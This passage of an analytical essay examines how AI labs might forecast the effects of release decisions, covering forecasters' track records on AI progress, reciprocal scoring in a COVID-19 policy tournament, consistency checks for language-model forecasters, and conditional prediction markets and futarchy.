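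LEAP participants have made similar errors more recently. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with results from the previous 18 months. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July.

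The largest surprise was in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. In October, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though formal validation could take several years.

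Panelists have raised their expectations, but not always by enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Superforecasters were no longer more cautious than experts on every question. They expected AI to reach eight hours in 2028, while the experts expected it in 2030.

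The panel has also forecast government limits on releases. In June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models, but it would have surprised anyone who expected several years without government intervention.

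Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, however, found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, partly because some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Forecasting one year ahead is probably easier than forecasting three or more years ahead, as the 2022 participants had to do.

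Todd gives a similar explanation for his own errors. He was unsure whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, so he predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so AI may soon do well on a test where it now scores almost nothing.

### Whether a wrong date makes the effect wrong

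The experts might still be right about what a capability would do, even if they were wrong about when it would arrive. Predicting epidemics requires knowledge of viruses, laboratories and terrorists, rather than the knowledge of AI trends needed to predict benchmarks.

The superforecasters' results seem to support this. These forecasters did worse than experts on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, but better than biosecurity experts and virologists at predicting how much AI would help novices. However, someone who always expects little from AI would get the same results, because AI improved quickly on the benchmarks but made no measurable difference in the trial. Parry and colleagues also warn that the differences between their groups are uncertain because the groups were small.

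The virology forecasts are less separate than the geologist's two judgments, because the date of an eruption doesn't change the shape of the valleys. In the invented example, the expert thought that a poor laboratory coach had only a 5% chance of matching the virologists. If the real chance was 60%, AI would have a 62% chance of passing, instead of the 12.5% she expected, and a pass would raise the risk only to about 0.4%, instead of 1.5%. Because she thought the test was harder than it was, she would expect a pass too late and overestimate how much it raised the risk.

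Suppose instead that she was right about the test but underestimated AI, which really had a 50% chance of being a useful coach by early 2026. Both of her forecasts would then have been too low. The baseline risk should have been 1.2%, and the risk after a pass about 2.2%.

A lab can't tell from the late date alone which mistake the experts made. The novices' results and the second panel's unchanged 0.3% are consistent with the test being easier to pass than the experts thought, at least for the models of mid-2025. But neither is strong evidence, and later models are much more capable.

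The estimate for safeguards depends less on dates, because it starts from an ability that would be directly dangerous, however hard or easy any test turns out to be. Dates matter more for deciding when to act on the estimate. The screening laws in the question could take years to pass, and a company that planned to finish its own protections by the date most of the panel gave for the virology test would have finished about five years late.

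## Scoring forecasts when no outcome will arrive: the COVID-19 policy tournament

Nobody can score a forecast about the option a lab rejects, and a score for a forecast of a rare catastrophe would come too late to be useful. Without a score, forecasters have less reason to work hard or to give their honest opinion. Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that may never have an answer, and tried it on policies against COVID-19.

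### Predicting the other team

The organizers recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median forecast, and her bonus falls with the square of her error:

bonus = maximum − k × (her forecast − the other team's median)²

Here k is a constant that the organizers choose. Suppose the question is how many lives a mask mandate would save, and a forecaster believes the answer is 20,000. If she expects the other team to study the same evidence competently, 20,000 is also her best guess about their median, so she scores best by saying what she believes. But if she expects their median to be 10,000, she scores best by saying 10,000, so the method depends on what forecasters think of one another.

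Karger and colleagues use a simple game to show what could go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick Google search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Once they all give the same answer, no player can gain by switching alone, because the answers would no longer match. The game therefore has three equilibria, one for each answer, and only one of them involves serious work.

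Several assumptions rule out the other two. Anna always does the modeling, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one player will. The prize is large enough to justify the effort. Everyone expects players who do the modeling to arrive at the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by matching Anna, and they have to do the modeling to find out what she will say. But the prize still doesn't depend on being right, so all three would win with 500 million even if the true figure were two billion.

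Reciprocal scoring is one of a family of methods, often called *peer prediction*, that pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 of them in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. In one of the simplest, two players of a computer game see the same picture and score if they give it the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx will write "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. More elaborate methods try to reward such knowledge. For example, a journal editor can't check directly whether a paper is good, but she can use one referee's verdict to predict how likely another is to approve it, and pay the first referee according to the accuracy of that prediction. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people to give their own answer and predict how everyone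 else will answer.

These methods can make people less honest. Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers played a peer-prediction game many times. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better than the truth, while workers who received a flat fee were more honest. Coordinating was unusually easy because the game had only two possible answers and the players could see what each combination would pay.

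### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, they asked people online for ten forecasts about June 30, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave illogical answers, which left 1,284 participants in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for coming closest to the real outcomes, and another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The researchers awarded the third group's prizes at random.

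| | People | Median error of best guesses | Median error of full range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring (real outcomes) | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| No scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Lower values are better. Zero is the average error of the group without scoring, and one unit is that group's standard deviation. The "full range" covers five percentiles per question, from the 5th to the 95th.

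For best guesses, reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against real outcomes (Brier scoring), and both worked better than no scoring. For the full range, reciprocal scoring was slightly but significantly worse than Brier scoring. Participants did well under reciprocal scoring without knowing what the superforecasters would say. Their median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, close to the 118,000 under Brier scoring but well above the superforecasters' median of 75,000. People who had to predict the superforecasters seem to have given their own best guess, as the researchers hoped.

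However, either kind of scoring improved the median best guess by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The superforecasters, who also competed on real outcomes, beat the Brier group by another 0.34 standard deviations, so who was forecasting mattered more than which of the two scoring methods the researchers used.

The test was also easier than the problem reciprocal scoring is meant to solve. The instructions described superforecasters as very accurate and told participants that the best way to win was to be accurate themselves. Real outcomes would decide the superforecasters' prizes, so they had a reason to aim for the truth. Lehmann therefore considers the experiment closer to scoring people against a trusted proxy for the truth than to having two groups predict each other. When two teams forecast the effects of a policy, neither team's bonus depends on what actually happens.

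### Imposing a policy overnight

For the second study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records, some of them from the FOCUS program. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, the teams forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then repeated the forecast for each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies, assuming the government implemented it nationwide immediately. Everyone worked alone for four days before seeing teammates' forecasts and joining the discussion.

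The organizers included the word "immediately" to remove the selection effect. Suppose they had asked how many people would die if the government introduced a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to do that when a pandemic is getting worse, so a forecaster could predict more deaths with a mandate even if she was sure that masks save lives. If the mandate starts today, she already knows how bad the pandemic is and doesn't have to imagine what would persuade politicians to act. The difference between her forecasts with and without the mandate is then an estimate of its causal effect. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) illustrates the selection effect with a steep carbon tax, which might look useless if politicians would pass it only after Florida was under water.

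The wording works only if forecasters also assume that nothing else has changed, as the organizers asked them to. A forecaster who imagines that the government acted overnight because of alarming secret data reintroduces the selection effect. This would be a particular risk in questions about AI labs, which often do have unpublished test results. A lab could avoid it by specifying in the question that the delay is unrelated to those results.

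A smaller problem is that the forecast without an immediate mandate, like the baseline in the epidemic forecasts, still includes the chance of a later one. If forecasters saw a 20% chance of a mandate within days anyway, the difference between the forecasts with and without an immediate mandate would understate its effect by about a fifth. Karger and colleagues suggest adding a question that rules out immediate implementation, but it would have to rule out later implementation too to remove the problem completely.

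### What the teams predicted

| Policy | Median forecast of deaths prevented in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, stay-at-home order and free masks together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
| Mask mandate | 20,750 |
| School closures, vaccine prize and contact tracing together | 20,000 |
| Free masks | 16,500 |
| School closures | 15,000 |
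| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
| Ban on indoor dining | 10,250 |
| University closures | 10,000 |
| Contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The forecasters expected the policies' effects to overlap. The separate forecasts for the three policies in the first row add up to 64,750 deaths prevented, but the forecast for all three together was 48,000.

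The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They agreed less at the 25th percentile (0.60) and the 75th percentile (0.74).

The sizes of the effects are less certain than their order. The table gives the median reductions that Karger and colleagues published, but subtracting the median death tolls they also published gives different results. A mask mandate then prevents 30,000 deaths instead of 20,750, and the vaccine prize prevents 15,000 instead of none. This is probably because the median of many people's differences need not equal the difference between their medians. The discrepancy would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to spend $20 billion on a prize.

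Later research supports part of the ranking. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 European regions which found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Other studies found little evidence that contact tracing reduced deaths. But several also found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The forecasters may have been imagining a stricter order than most American states adopted. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* suggests another possibility, that researchers estimated what a stay-at-home order adds to other restrictions, while forecasters estimated its total effect.

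Even if the forecasts matched the research perfectly, that would be weak evidence of foresight. Astral Codex Ten points out that forecasters could have found the best existing paper on COVID-19 policies and copied its conclusions. The teams did consult published models, and Karger and colleagues chose policies that researchers had already studied extensively.

The forecasts that could be checked directly were poor. The median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and forecasters gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These errors probably affected the policy forecasts too, since a measure that prevents a given share of infections saves more lives in a larger epidemic. Reciprocal scoring did nothing to discourage the mistake, because a forecaster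 who correctly expected more than 300,000 deaths in 2021 would have earned a smaller bonus for saying so.

### Errors that both teams share

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for their method. In their model, a forecaster cares somewhat about being right and somewhat about the bonus, so her best forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

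Here α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the bonus. A larger bonus encourages her to do more research, but it also leads her to give more weight to what other people will say. This does no harm in the model, which assumes that everyone's information is right on average and that their errors are independent, so she expects the others' average to equal the truth.

That assumption fails if everyone relies on the same misleading study, because both teams then make the same mistake and earn their bonuses for agreeing. Larger teams would not help, just as averaging more experts did little to improve the forecasts in DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment.

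Reciprocal scoring can reward a forecaster for abandoning a better forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it later did. Suppose someone at the time believed the chance was 30%, and the organizers scored her against the superforecasters' figure. Her honest forecast would have had a squared error of about 0.08, which she could have reduced to zero by saying 2.3%. Against the real outcome, the squared error would have been 0.49 for the honest forecast and 0.95 for the copied one.

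Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster has no reason to expect bias from people with excellent records. That is reasonable for the subjects on which they earned those records. But a forecaster who knows how far superforecasters underestimated AI progress might expect their AI forecasts to be too cautious and adjust her own to match. In 2022, Karger and colleagues accepted that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth" and that the problem is worse for policy effects, which nobody can check later. They propose pairing questions that will eventually have answers with reciprocal versions, so researchers can learn how far the two kinds of score diverge over longer periods.

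Private information causes a different problem. To score well, a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if she thinks nobody on the other team has seen it. The proposed remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With 12 opponents, about as many as in the COVID-19 tournament, it is 28%. With 50 opponents who each have a 1% chance, it is 61%. Confidential test results from an AI lab would not reach the other team unless the lab briefed both teams.

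In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always given their true beliefs, and the other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average. The most common reason was that their own team's median, even if wrong, seemed a good guide to the other team's. Three people thought they had information that the other team lacked.

Forecasters might also be lazy, or agree on answers with a friend on the other team. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues suggest anonymous teams, visible contributions to discussions, prizes for good explanations and more than two teams. These precautions could reduce cheating, but honest and hard-working teams can still make the same mistake.

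*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), a later proposal, deals with private information more directly. Forecasters report one at a time and see all the earlier reports. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The final forecast determines everyone's payment, except that the last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Someone with unusual information has a reason to reveal it, because the final forecaster will see the report and take it into account. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium again assumes that forecasters' information is independent of one another's given the truth, so a misleading study that everyone has read could still skew the final forecast.

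Lehmann concludes that the evidence for peer-prediction methods is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet, partly because participants rarely understand how the more complicated ones work. Reciprocal scoring is one of the easier methods to explain and has some of the more promising results. A lab could reasonably use it to keep forecasters working hard on a question that can't be resolved, but should not treat agreement between the forecasting teams as a measure of accuracy.

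### Checking forecasts against the rules of probability

A lab can test some forecasts without waiting for an outcome or consulting a second team. It can use a *consistency check* to see whether a forecaster's answers to related questions obey the rules of probability. For example, P(Y) must equal the average of P(Y | X) and P(Y | not X), weighted by the chances of X and not X, as in the formula for the epidemic forecasts.

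Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a serious incident if a lab delays a model, a 20% chance if it releases the model now, and a 25% chance overall. If she thinks the two decisions are equally likely, the overall figure should be 15%. No probability of delay could produce 25%, because a weighted average of 10% and 20% can't be higher than 20%.

A trader could take advantage of this. By her own figures, the forecaster should be willing to buy a ticket worth $100 if there is an incident for $25, and to sell it for $10 if the lab delays or $20 if it releases now. The trader sells her the ticket and buys it back at whichever price applies. Whether or not there is an incident, she loses $15 if the lab delays or $5 if it releases now.

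In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) explains the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a forecaster is safe from a guaranteed loss like this if and only if some set of probabilities fits all of their answers. But those probabilities could be badly wrong. If delay and release were equally likely, forecasts of 60%, 80% and 70% would pass the check even with a real risk close to zero.

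In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are usually accurate. They gave language models thousands of sets of related questions and measured how badly the answers violated ten consistency rules. They compared these violations with the models' Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known. A high correlation means that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

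| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| The rule for P(Y) above | 0.20 / 0.77 | −0.11 / 0.06 |
| P(Y) + P(not Y) = 1 | 0.60 / 0.67 | −0.36 / −0.13 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 / 0.85 | 0.49 / 0.66 |

The first number in each cell measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee, and the second uses a statistical measure. Some rules predicted accuracy much better than others. The rule for P(Y) looks most relevant to a release decision, but inconsistency under it was almost unrelated to accuracy on the news questions. The ten rules together predicted accuracy better, but Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to stronger models being both more consistent and more accurate. They also tested only a small selection of models, so a lab can't assume the same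 figures would hold for a panel of people.

Inconsistency was common. Forecasts from OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke the rule for P(Y) by more than the researchers' tolerance in almost half of the cases. Newer models may do better on simple rules. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models correctly handle questions where only one of several events can happen or where one event implies another.

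Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions and found no reliable improvement in accuracy. A forecaster can also pass several of the consistency checks by answering 50% to every question.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They took forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news, and compared several ways of reconciling contradictory answers.

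| Method | Change in Brier score | Contradictions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts, without special training | 4.0% worse | All |
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | 2.8% better | All |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each | 9.3% better | 82–90% |

When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement fell to 2.7%. If forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the reasoning behind them can help identify which. A lab could use reasoning this way with people by showing a forecaster her inconsistent answers and asking her to reconsider the arguments for each, instead of correcting the numbers for her.

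Correct causal forecasts can also fail the rule for P(Y). In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the lab delayed 31% and the overall chance of an incident was 9.9%. Weighted by how often the lab chose each option, the conditional forecasts of 15.9% with delay and 7.1% with release average to that figure. The causal forecasts of 7.4% with delay and 14.8% with release average to 12.5%. They fail the check even though they are exactly right, because the rule is about what happens when the lab makes its own choices. Other checks still work for causal forecasts. For example, if someone imposes a delay, a major incident can't be more likely than an incident of any size.

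## Conditional markets and the dispute over what their prices mean

A lab could let people bet on what would follow from each of its options instead of asking a panel. In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when it rains tomorrow trades at 30 cents, the price implies about a 30% chance of rain. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The organizers don't need to decide in advance who knows most about the weather.

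### Bets that may be cancelled

A *conditional market* is a prediction market that cancels its bets unless a stated event happens. In a 1999 article, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to advise decisions, as he recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. A standard example is a company's decision about whether to dismiss its chief executive.

Suppose Tesla's board will decide next week whether to dismiss Elon Musk, and wants to know which choice would lead to a higher share price in six months.

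1. The board opens two markets on the future share price, one for the case where it dismisses Musk and one for the case where it keeps him.
2. Traders buy and sell contracts in both. Each contract pays the actual share price in six months.
3. The board makes its decision. If it keeps Musk, the dismissal market refunds everyone's money, and the other market continues.
4. Six months later, the remaining contracts pay out.

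If contracts cost $260 in the dismissal market and $250 in the other just before the decision, dismissing Musk would seem to add $10 to the value of a share.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a *decision market* as a set of conditional markets, one per option, combined with a rule for choosing an option based on their prices. The simplest rule is to choose the option with the best price. *Futarchy* is Hanson's proposal to govern this way. Citizens would still choose a measure of national welfare democratically, but the government would adopt whichever policies would raise it most, judging by market prices.

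### What the price includes

The main objection to futarchy follows from the refund.

1. A trader in the dismissal market gains or loses money only if the board dismisses Musk.
2. She should therefore bet on what the shares will be worth in the cases where that happens, and ignore all the others.
3. The price is therefore a conditional forecast, which reflects what a dismissal reveals about Tesla as well as what it causes.

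In an invented example, Tesla has unpublished sales figures that are equally likely to be good or bad. If Musk stays, the shares will be worth $300 with good figures and $200 with bad ones. Dismissing him would add $10 in either case. The board, which has seen the figures, dismisses Musk 80% of the time if they are bad and 20% if they are good.

| | Correct market price | Average share price if the choice ignored the figures |
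|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | $230 | $260 |
| Keep | $280 | $250 |
| Apparent effect of dismissal | −$50 | +$10 |

Traders can understand all of this and still set prices that would mislead the board. A trader who paid $260 for a dismissal contract because that is the right causal figure would lose an average of $30 whenever the bet went ahead. The causal figure and the average payout differ for the same reason as in the earlier example of a lab that mostly delays dangerous models.

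If the decision has no set date, a collapse in the share price might cause the dismissal rather than result from it. Setting a date solves this related problem but doesn't change what the board already knows.

Hanson has discussed this bias since 1999 under the name "decision selection bias". In 2015, a blogger called Anders_H described it more generally in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In the post's example, American voters use a market to find out whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. There are seven equally likely worlds, and in each one the choice of president has no effect on whether North Korea attacks.

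| | Worlds where Clinton wins | Worlds where Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power | 2, with an attack in 1 | 2, with an attack in 1 |
| A rival overthrows Kim | 1, with no attack | 2, with no attack |
| Chance of an attack | 1 in 3 | 1 in 4 |

If someone imposed either president on all seven worlds, the chance of an attack would be 2 in 7. The market would still make Clinton look more dangerous, because she wins more often in the worlds where Kim survives.

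Nobody in this example has secret information. Anders_H explains in the comments that the problem arises when traders expect an event after they trade to affect both the decision and the outcome. The blogger Dynomight, in a passage that Hanson quotes, credits Anders_H and a 2017 post by a writer called abramdemski with making essentially the same point earlier. Dynomight's June 2025 essay brought the dispute to a much wider audience.

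Anders_H suggested two remedies. First, voters could run a separate market for each combination of president and North Korean leader, then weight the prices by the chance that Kim survives, as in Pearl's formula. This requires traders to agree on which hidden factors matter, and the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of factors. The second remedy is to promise that the market prices alone will determine the choice.

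### The coin that is worth more because it might be bad

Dynomight's essay argues against the second remedy. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. If someone will scan the coin before the flip and refund the bet unless the coin favors heads, the contract is worth 60 cents, because the trader can no longer lose money on the 20% coin.

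A market can have the same effect as the scanner. If the flip goes ahead only when the final price is above 50 cents, it is more likely to go ahead when other traders have found evidence that the coin favors heads. So a trader should bid more than 40 cents, even if she thinks the chance of heads is only 40%.

The bias can also rank two options in the wrong order. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the more expensive contract and cancel the bets on the other. Someone who only wanted heads would choose coin A.

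But a trader should bid more for coin B if other traders might find out which kind it is. If it always lands heads, they will push its price up, the organizer will flip it, and she will win. If it always lands tails, they will push its price down, the organizer won't flip it, and she will get her money back.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let q be the chance that traders learn the truth before the market closes, and suppose that the organizer flips coin B if they don't. Then

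fair price of a coin B contract = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41q).

The denominator is the chance that the bet goes ahead, which it does unless traders discover that the coin always lands tails. The fair price is slightly above the 60 cents for coin A when q is only 5%, and rises to 74 cents when q is 50%.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold, tried this in a real market with the same two coins and promised to reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Traders bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted. Coin B's price soon reached 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. Another user opened more markets based on the two coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

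The experiment shows that traders respond to the refund in this way, but not that the market would have made a bad choice. By the time the market closed, everyone knew what coin B was, and Dynomight accepts that the prices then reflected causality. Flipping coin B if it always lands heads, and coin A otherwise, gives an 84% chance of heads, compared with 60% for always flipping coin A. The high early price would have misled only someone who acted on it before the reveal.

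Dynomight therefore proposed a harder version. Every day, the organizer draws a random number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes immediately, and if it is 2, the organizer reveals the nature of coin B. The market is equally likely to close before or after the reveal, so the fair price of coin B before either event is 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organizer flips the worse coin.

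In this case the loss from the mistake is only one percentage point, but it could be much larger. By the same calculation, a trick coin with a 45% chance of always landing heads would trade at 62 cents, still above coin A. Putting the market in charge prevents a board from acting on secret figures, but it doesn't remove the problem by itself, because news that may arrive during trading can still distort the prices.

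The Manifold newsletter objects that the experiment is artificial, since traders knew the exact odds, the organizer had scheduled a reveal, and the closing price alone determined the choice. It compares the result to gerrymandering, which is a real problem for democracies but not a reason to abandon them. The argument doesn't depend on exact odds, because rough estimates would lead traders to make the same kind of bet. The scheduled reveal does matter, but AI labs are often in a very similar situation when they decide on a release while still waiting for safety test results.

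Manifold users also ran a friendlier test, using conditional markets to play rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, traders bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played each of the three moves, and Manifold played the move with the highest price. Manifold won 4–3. A player choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is almost no evidence either way, and the newsletter doesn't consider it a meaningful test.

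### Hanson's reply and a lab's secret tests

Hanson agrees that both coin markets produce badly biased prices and that relying on them would be a mistake. But he argues that the bias arises only when new information appears after traders set the prices and then influences the decision. The information may be public news or something that the deciders know and traders do not. He advises people who run decision markets to avoid this sequence.

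The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that conditional prices don't always measure causal effects, but they disagree about how often an organization can keep the difference small. The answer depends on the organization, and keeping the difference small is hard for a lab with confidential test results.

One of Hanson's remedies is for the organizers to announce the exact time of their decision just before they make it, so that traders don't have to worry about later news. This would work for a test result due next month, but not for one that the lab's managers received last month, because traders would still wonder what the managers knew. The lab could promise to follow the prices whatever its tests had found, but then it would be ignoring its best evidence, and traders might reasonably doubt that a lab with an alarming result would keep the promise.

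Hanson also recommends allowing people with inside information to trade. If the staff who ran the tests know that a model is dangerous, their bets should raise the price of an incident under both release and delay, and the remaining difference between the two prices should be close to the effect of delay. This is the only remedy that uses the secret results. But a public market would reveal something about those results to rivals and attackers. It would also let employees profit from an incident they could help to cause.

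Outsiders may stop trading too. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an analysis of markets that run online organizations, gives an example in which a proposer keeps important details secret. A skeptic who bets against the proposal would make $26,000 if it is bad, but lose $60,000 if the hidden details are good. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it is bad, but she would still lose $8,400 on average, so she doesn't trade.

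A lab could avoid most of these difficulties with an internal market open only to staff who have seen the tests. Such a market would lack outsiders' knowledge and might have only a few dozen traders. Executives would also have to share with the traders whatever else might influence their decision, such as a rival's plans.

For decisions with no fixed date, Hanson suggests adding "wait" as an option. In the harder coin market, a new set of markets would open just before each possible closing time, with a choice between coin A, coin B and deciding later. This suits a release decision well, since a lab can usually wait another month. But it only helps with results that haven't arrived, not with results the lab is keeping secret.

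The last remedy is to make some decisions at random, so that the choice reveals nothing. This removes the bias whatever the lab knows, but the lab must be willing to follow the random result in those cases.

A simpler approach is to share the relevant results with traders before trading begins, as with a panel of forecasters. A short summary, such as whether the model passed each safety test, could leave out sensitive details like how to get around a safeguard.

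### Good policies that look like bad news

A further criticism is that markets can create the bias even without a secretive board. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an essay from January 2026, describes a hypothetical proposal for a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would cost half a billion dollars and slightly reduce national welfare. But if people think the market would approve such a luxury only in good times, they will expect higher welfare with the bull than without it, and the market will approve it.

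Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, that welfare is 100 points higher in good times, and that the bull costs 5 points. If the market approves the bull in 60% of good times and 40% of bad times, then

price gap = (0.6 − 0.4) × 100 − 5 = +15.

The bull looks beneficial because approval is weak evidence of something that matters much more than the bull does. A bailout before a financial crisis has the opposite problem. It might help, but the market could reject it because approval would suggest that a crisis was coming. Delaying an AI model has the same problem as the bailout.

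It isn't obvious why approval would become linked to good times. A trader who expects good times could buy in both markets, which would raise both prices and leave the gap between them unchanged. The essay argues that she would rather not tie up money in a market that will probably cancel her bet. If she believes the bull and good times go together, she will buy only in the approval market, which helps make the belief true. The essay calls this a superstition and accepts that traders could just as easily come to believe the reverse. Its account of how the bias could sustain itself is plausible, but supports a weaker conclusion than its claim that futarchy would usually fail in this way.

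The essay's only real-world evidence besides the coin experiment comes from Ford, which ran internal markets in the mid-2000s on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Features with low or intermediate prices did much worse than the prices implied. According to the essay, traders probably assumed that Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit. However, Ford later told the researchers who studied the markets that it had never shown some of the features to customers, and it may have cancelled those bets. The data are therefore weak evidence about selection.

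### MetaDAO

MetaDAO uses conditional markets to make decisions about real money. It runs on the Solana blockchain and provides markets for *decentralized autonomous organizations* (DAOs), whose members manage a shared treasury through software. Members of most DAOs vote on proposals, but in MetaDAO's system they trade on them. Reith and Slusallek (2024), in *Security Peer Review*, describe how this works for a proposal to pay a developer.

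1. The proposer opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market for META, MetaDAO's own token, and supplies some money to get trading started.
2. A trader deposits, say, 100 USDC, a digital currency worth about $100. She receives 100 pass-dollars and 100 fail-dollars.
3. If she likes the proposal, she uses her pass-dollars to buy pass-META, which will become ordinary META if the proposal passes.
4. At the end, the software compares the average price of META over time in the two markets. If the pass price is higher by a set margin, it carries out the proposal.
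5. Tokens from the winning side turn back into ordinary META and USDC, and those from the losing side become worthless.

If the proposal fails, the trader's pass-META is worthless, but her 100 fail-dollars turn back into 100 USDC. She ends up where she started, so this is another way of cancelling a bet. Anders_H worried that trades would be hard to reverse once the winners had withdrawn their profits, but this design solves that problem because they can't withdraw anything until the decision.

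Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a proposal to cut an organization's token rewards by 70%, with a threshold of 3%. If the average price in the fail market were $10, the average in the pass market would have to be at least $10.30 for the proposal to pass.

Averaging makes it harder to change the result with a last-minute purchase. But Reith and Slusallek found that the average kept updating after trading was supposed to end, so a large late movement could reverse the result if nobody finalized the proposal promptly. MetaDAO accepted that risk but fixed a more serious flaw that allowed one proposal to settle the markets of another.

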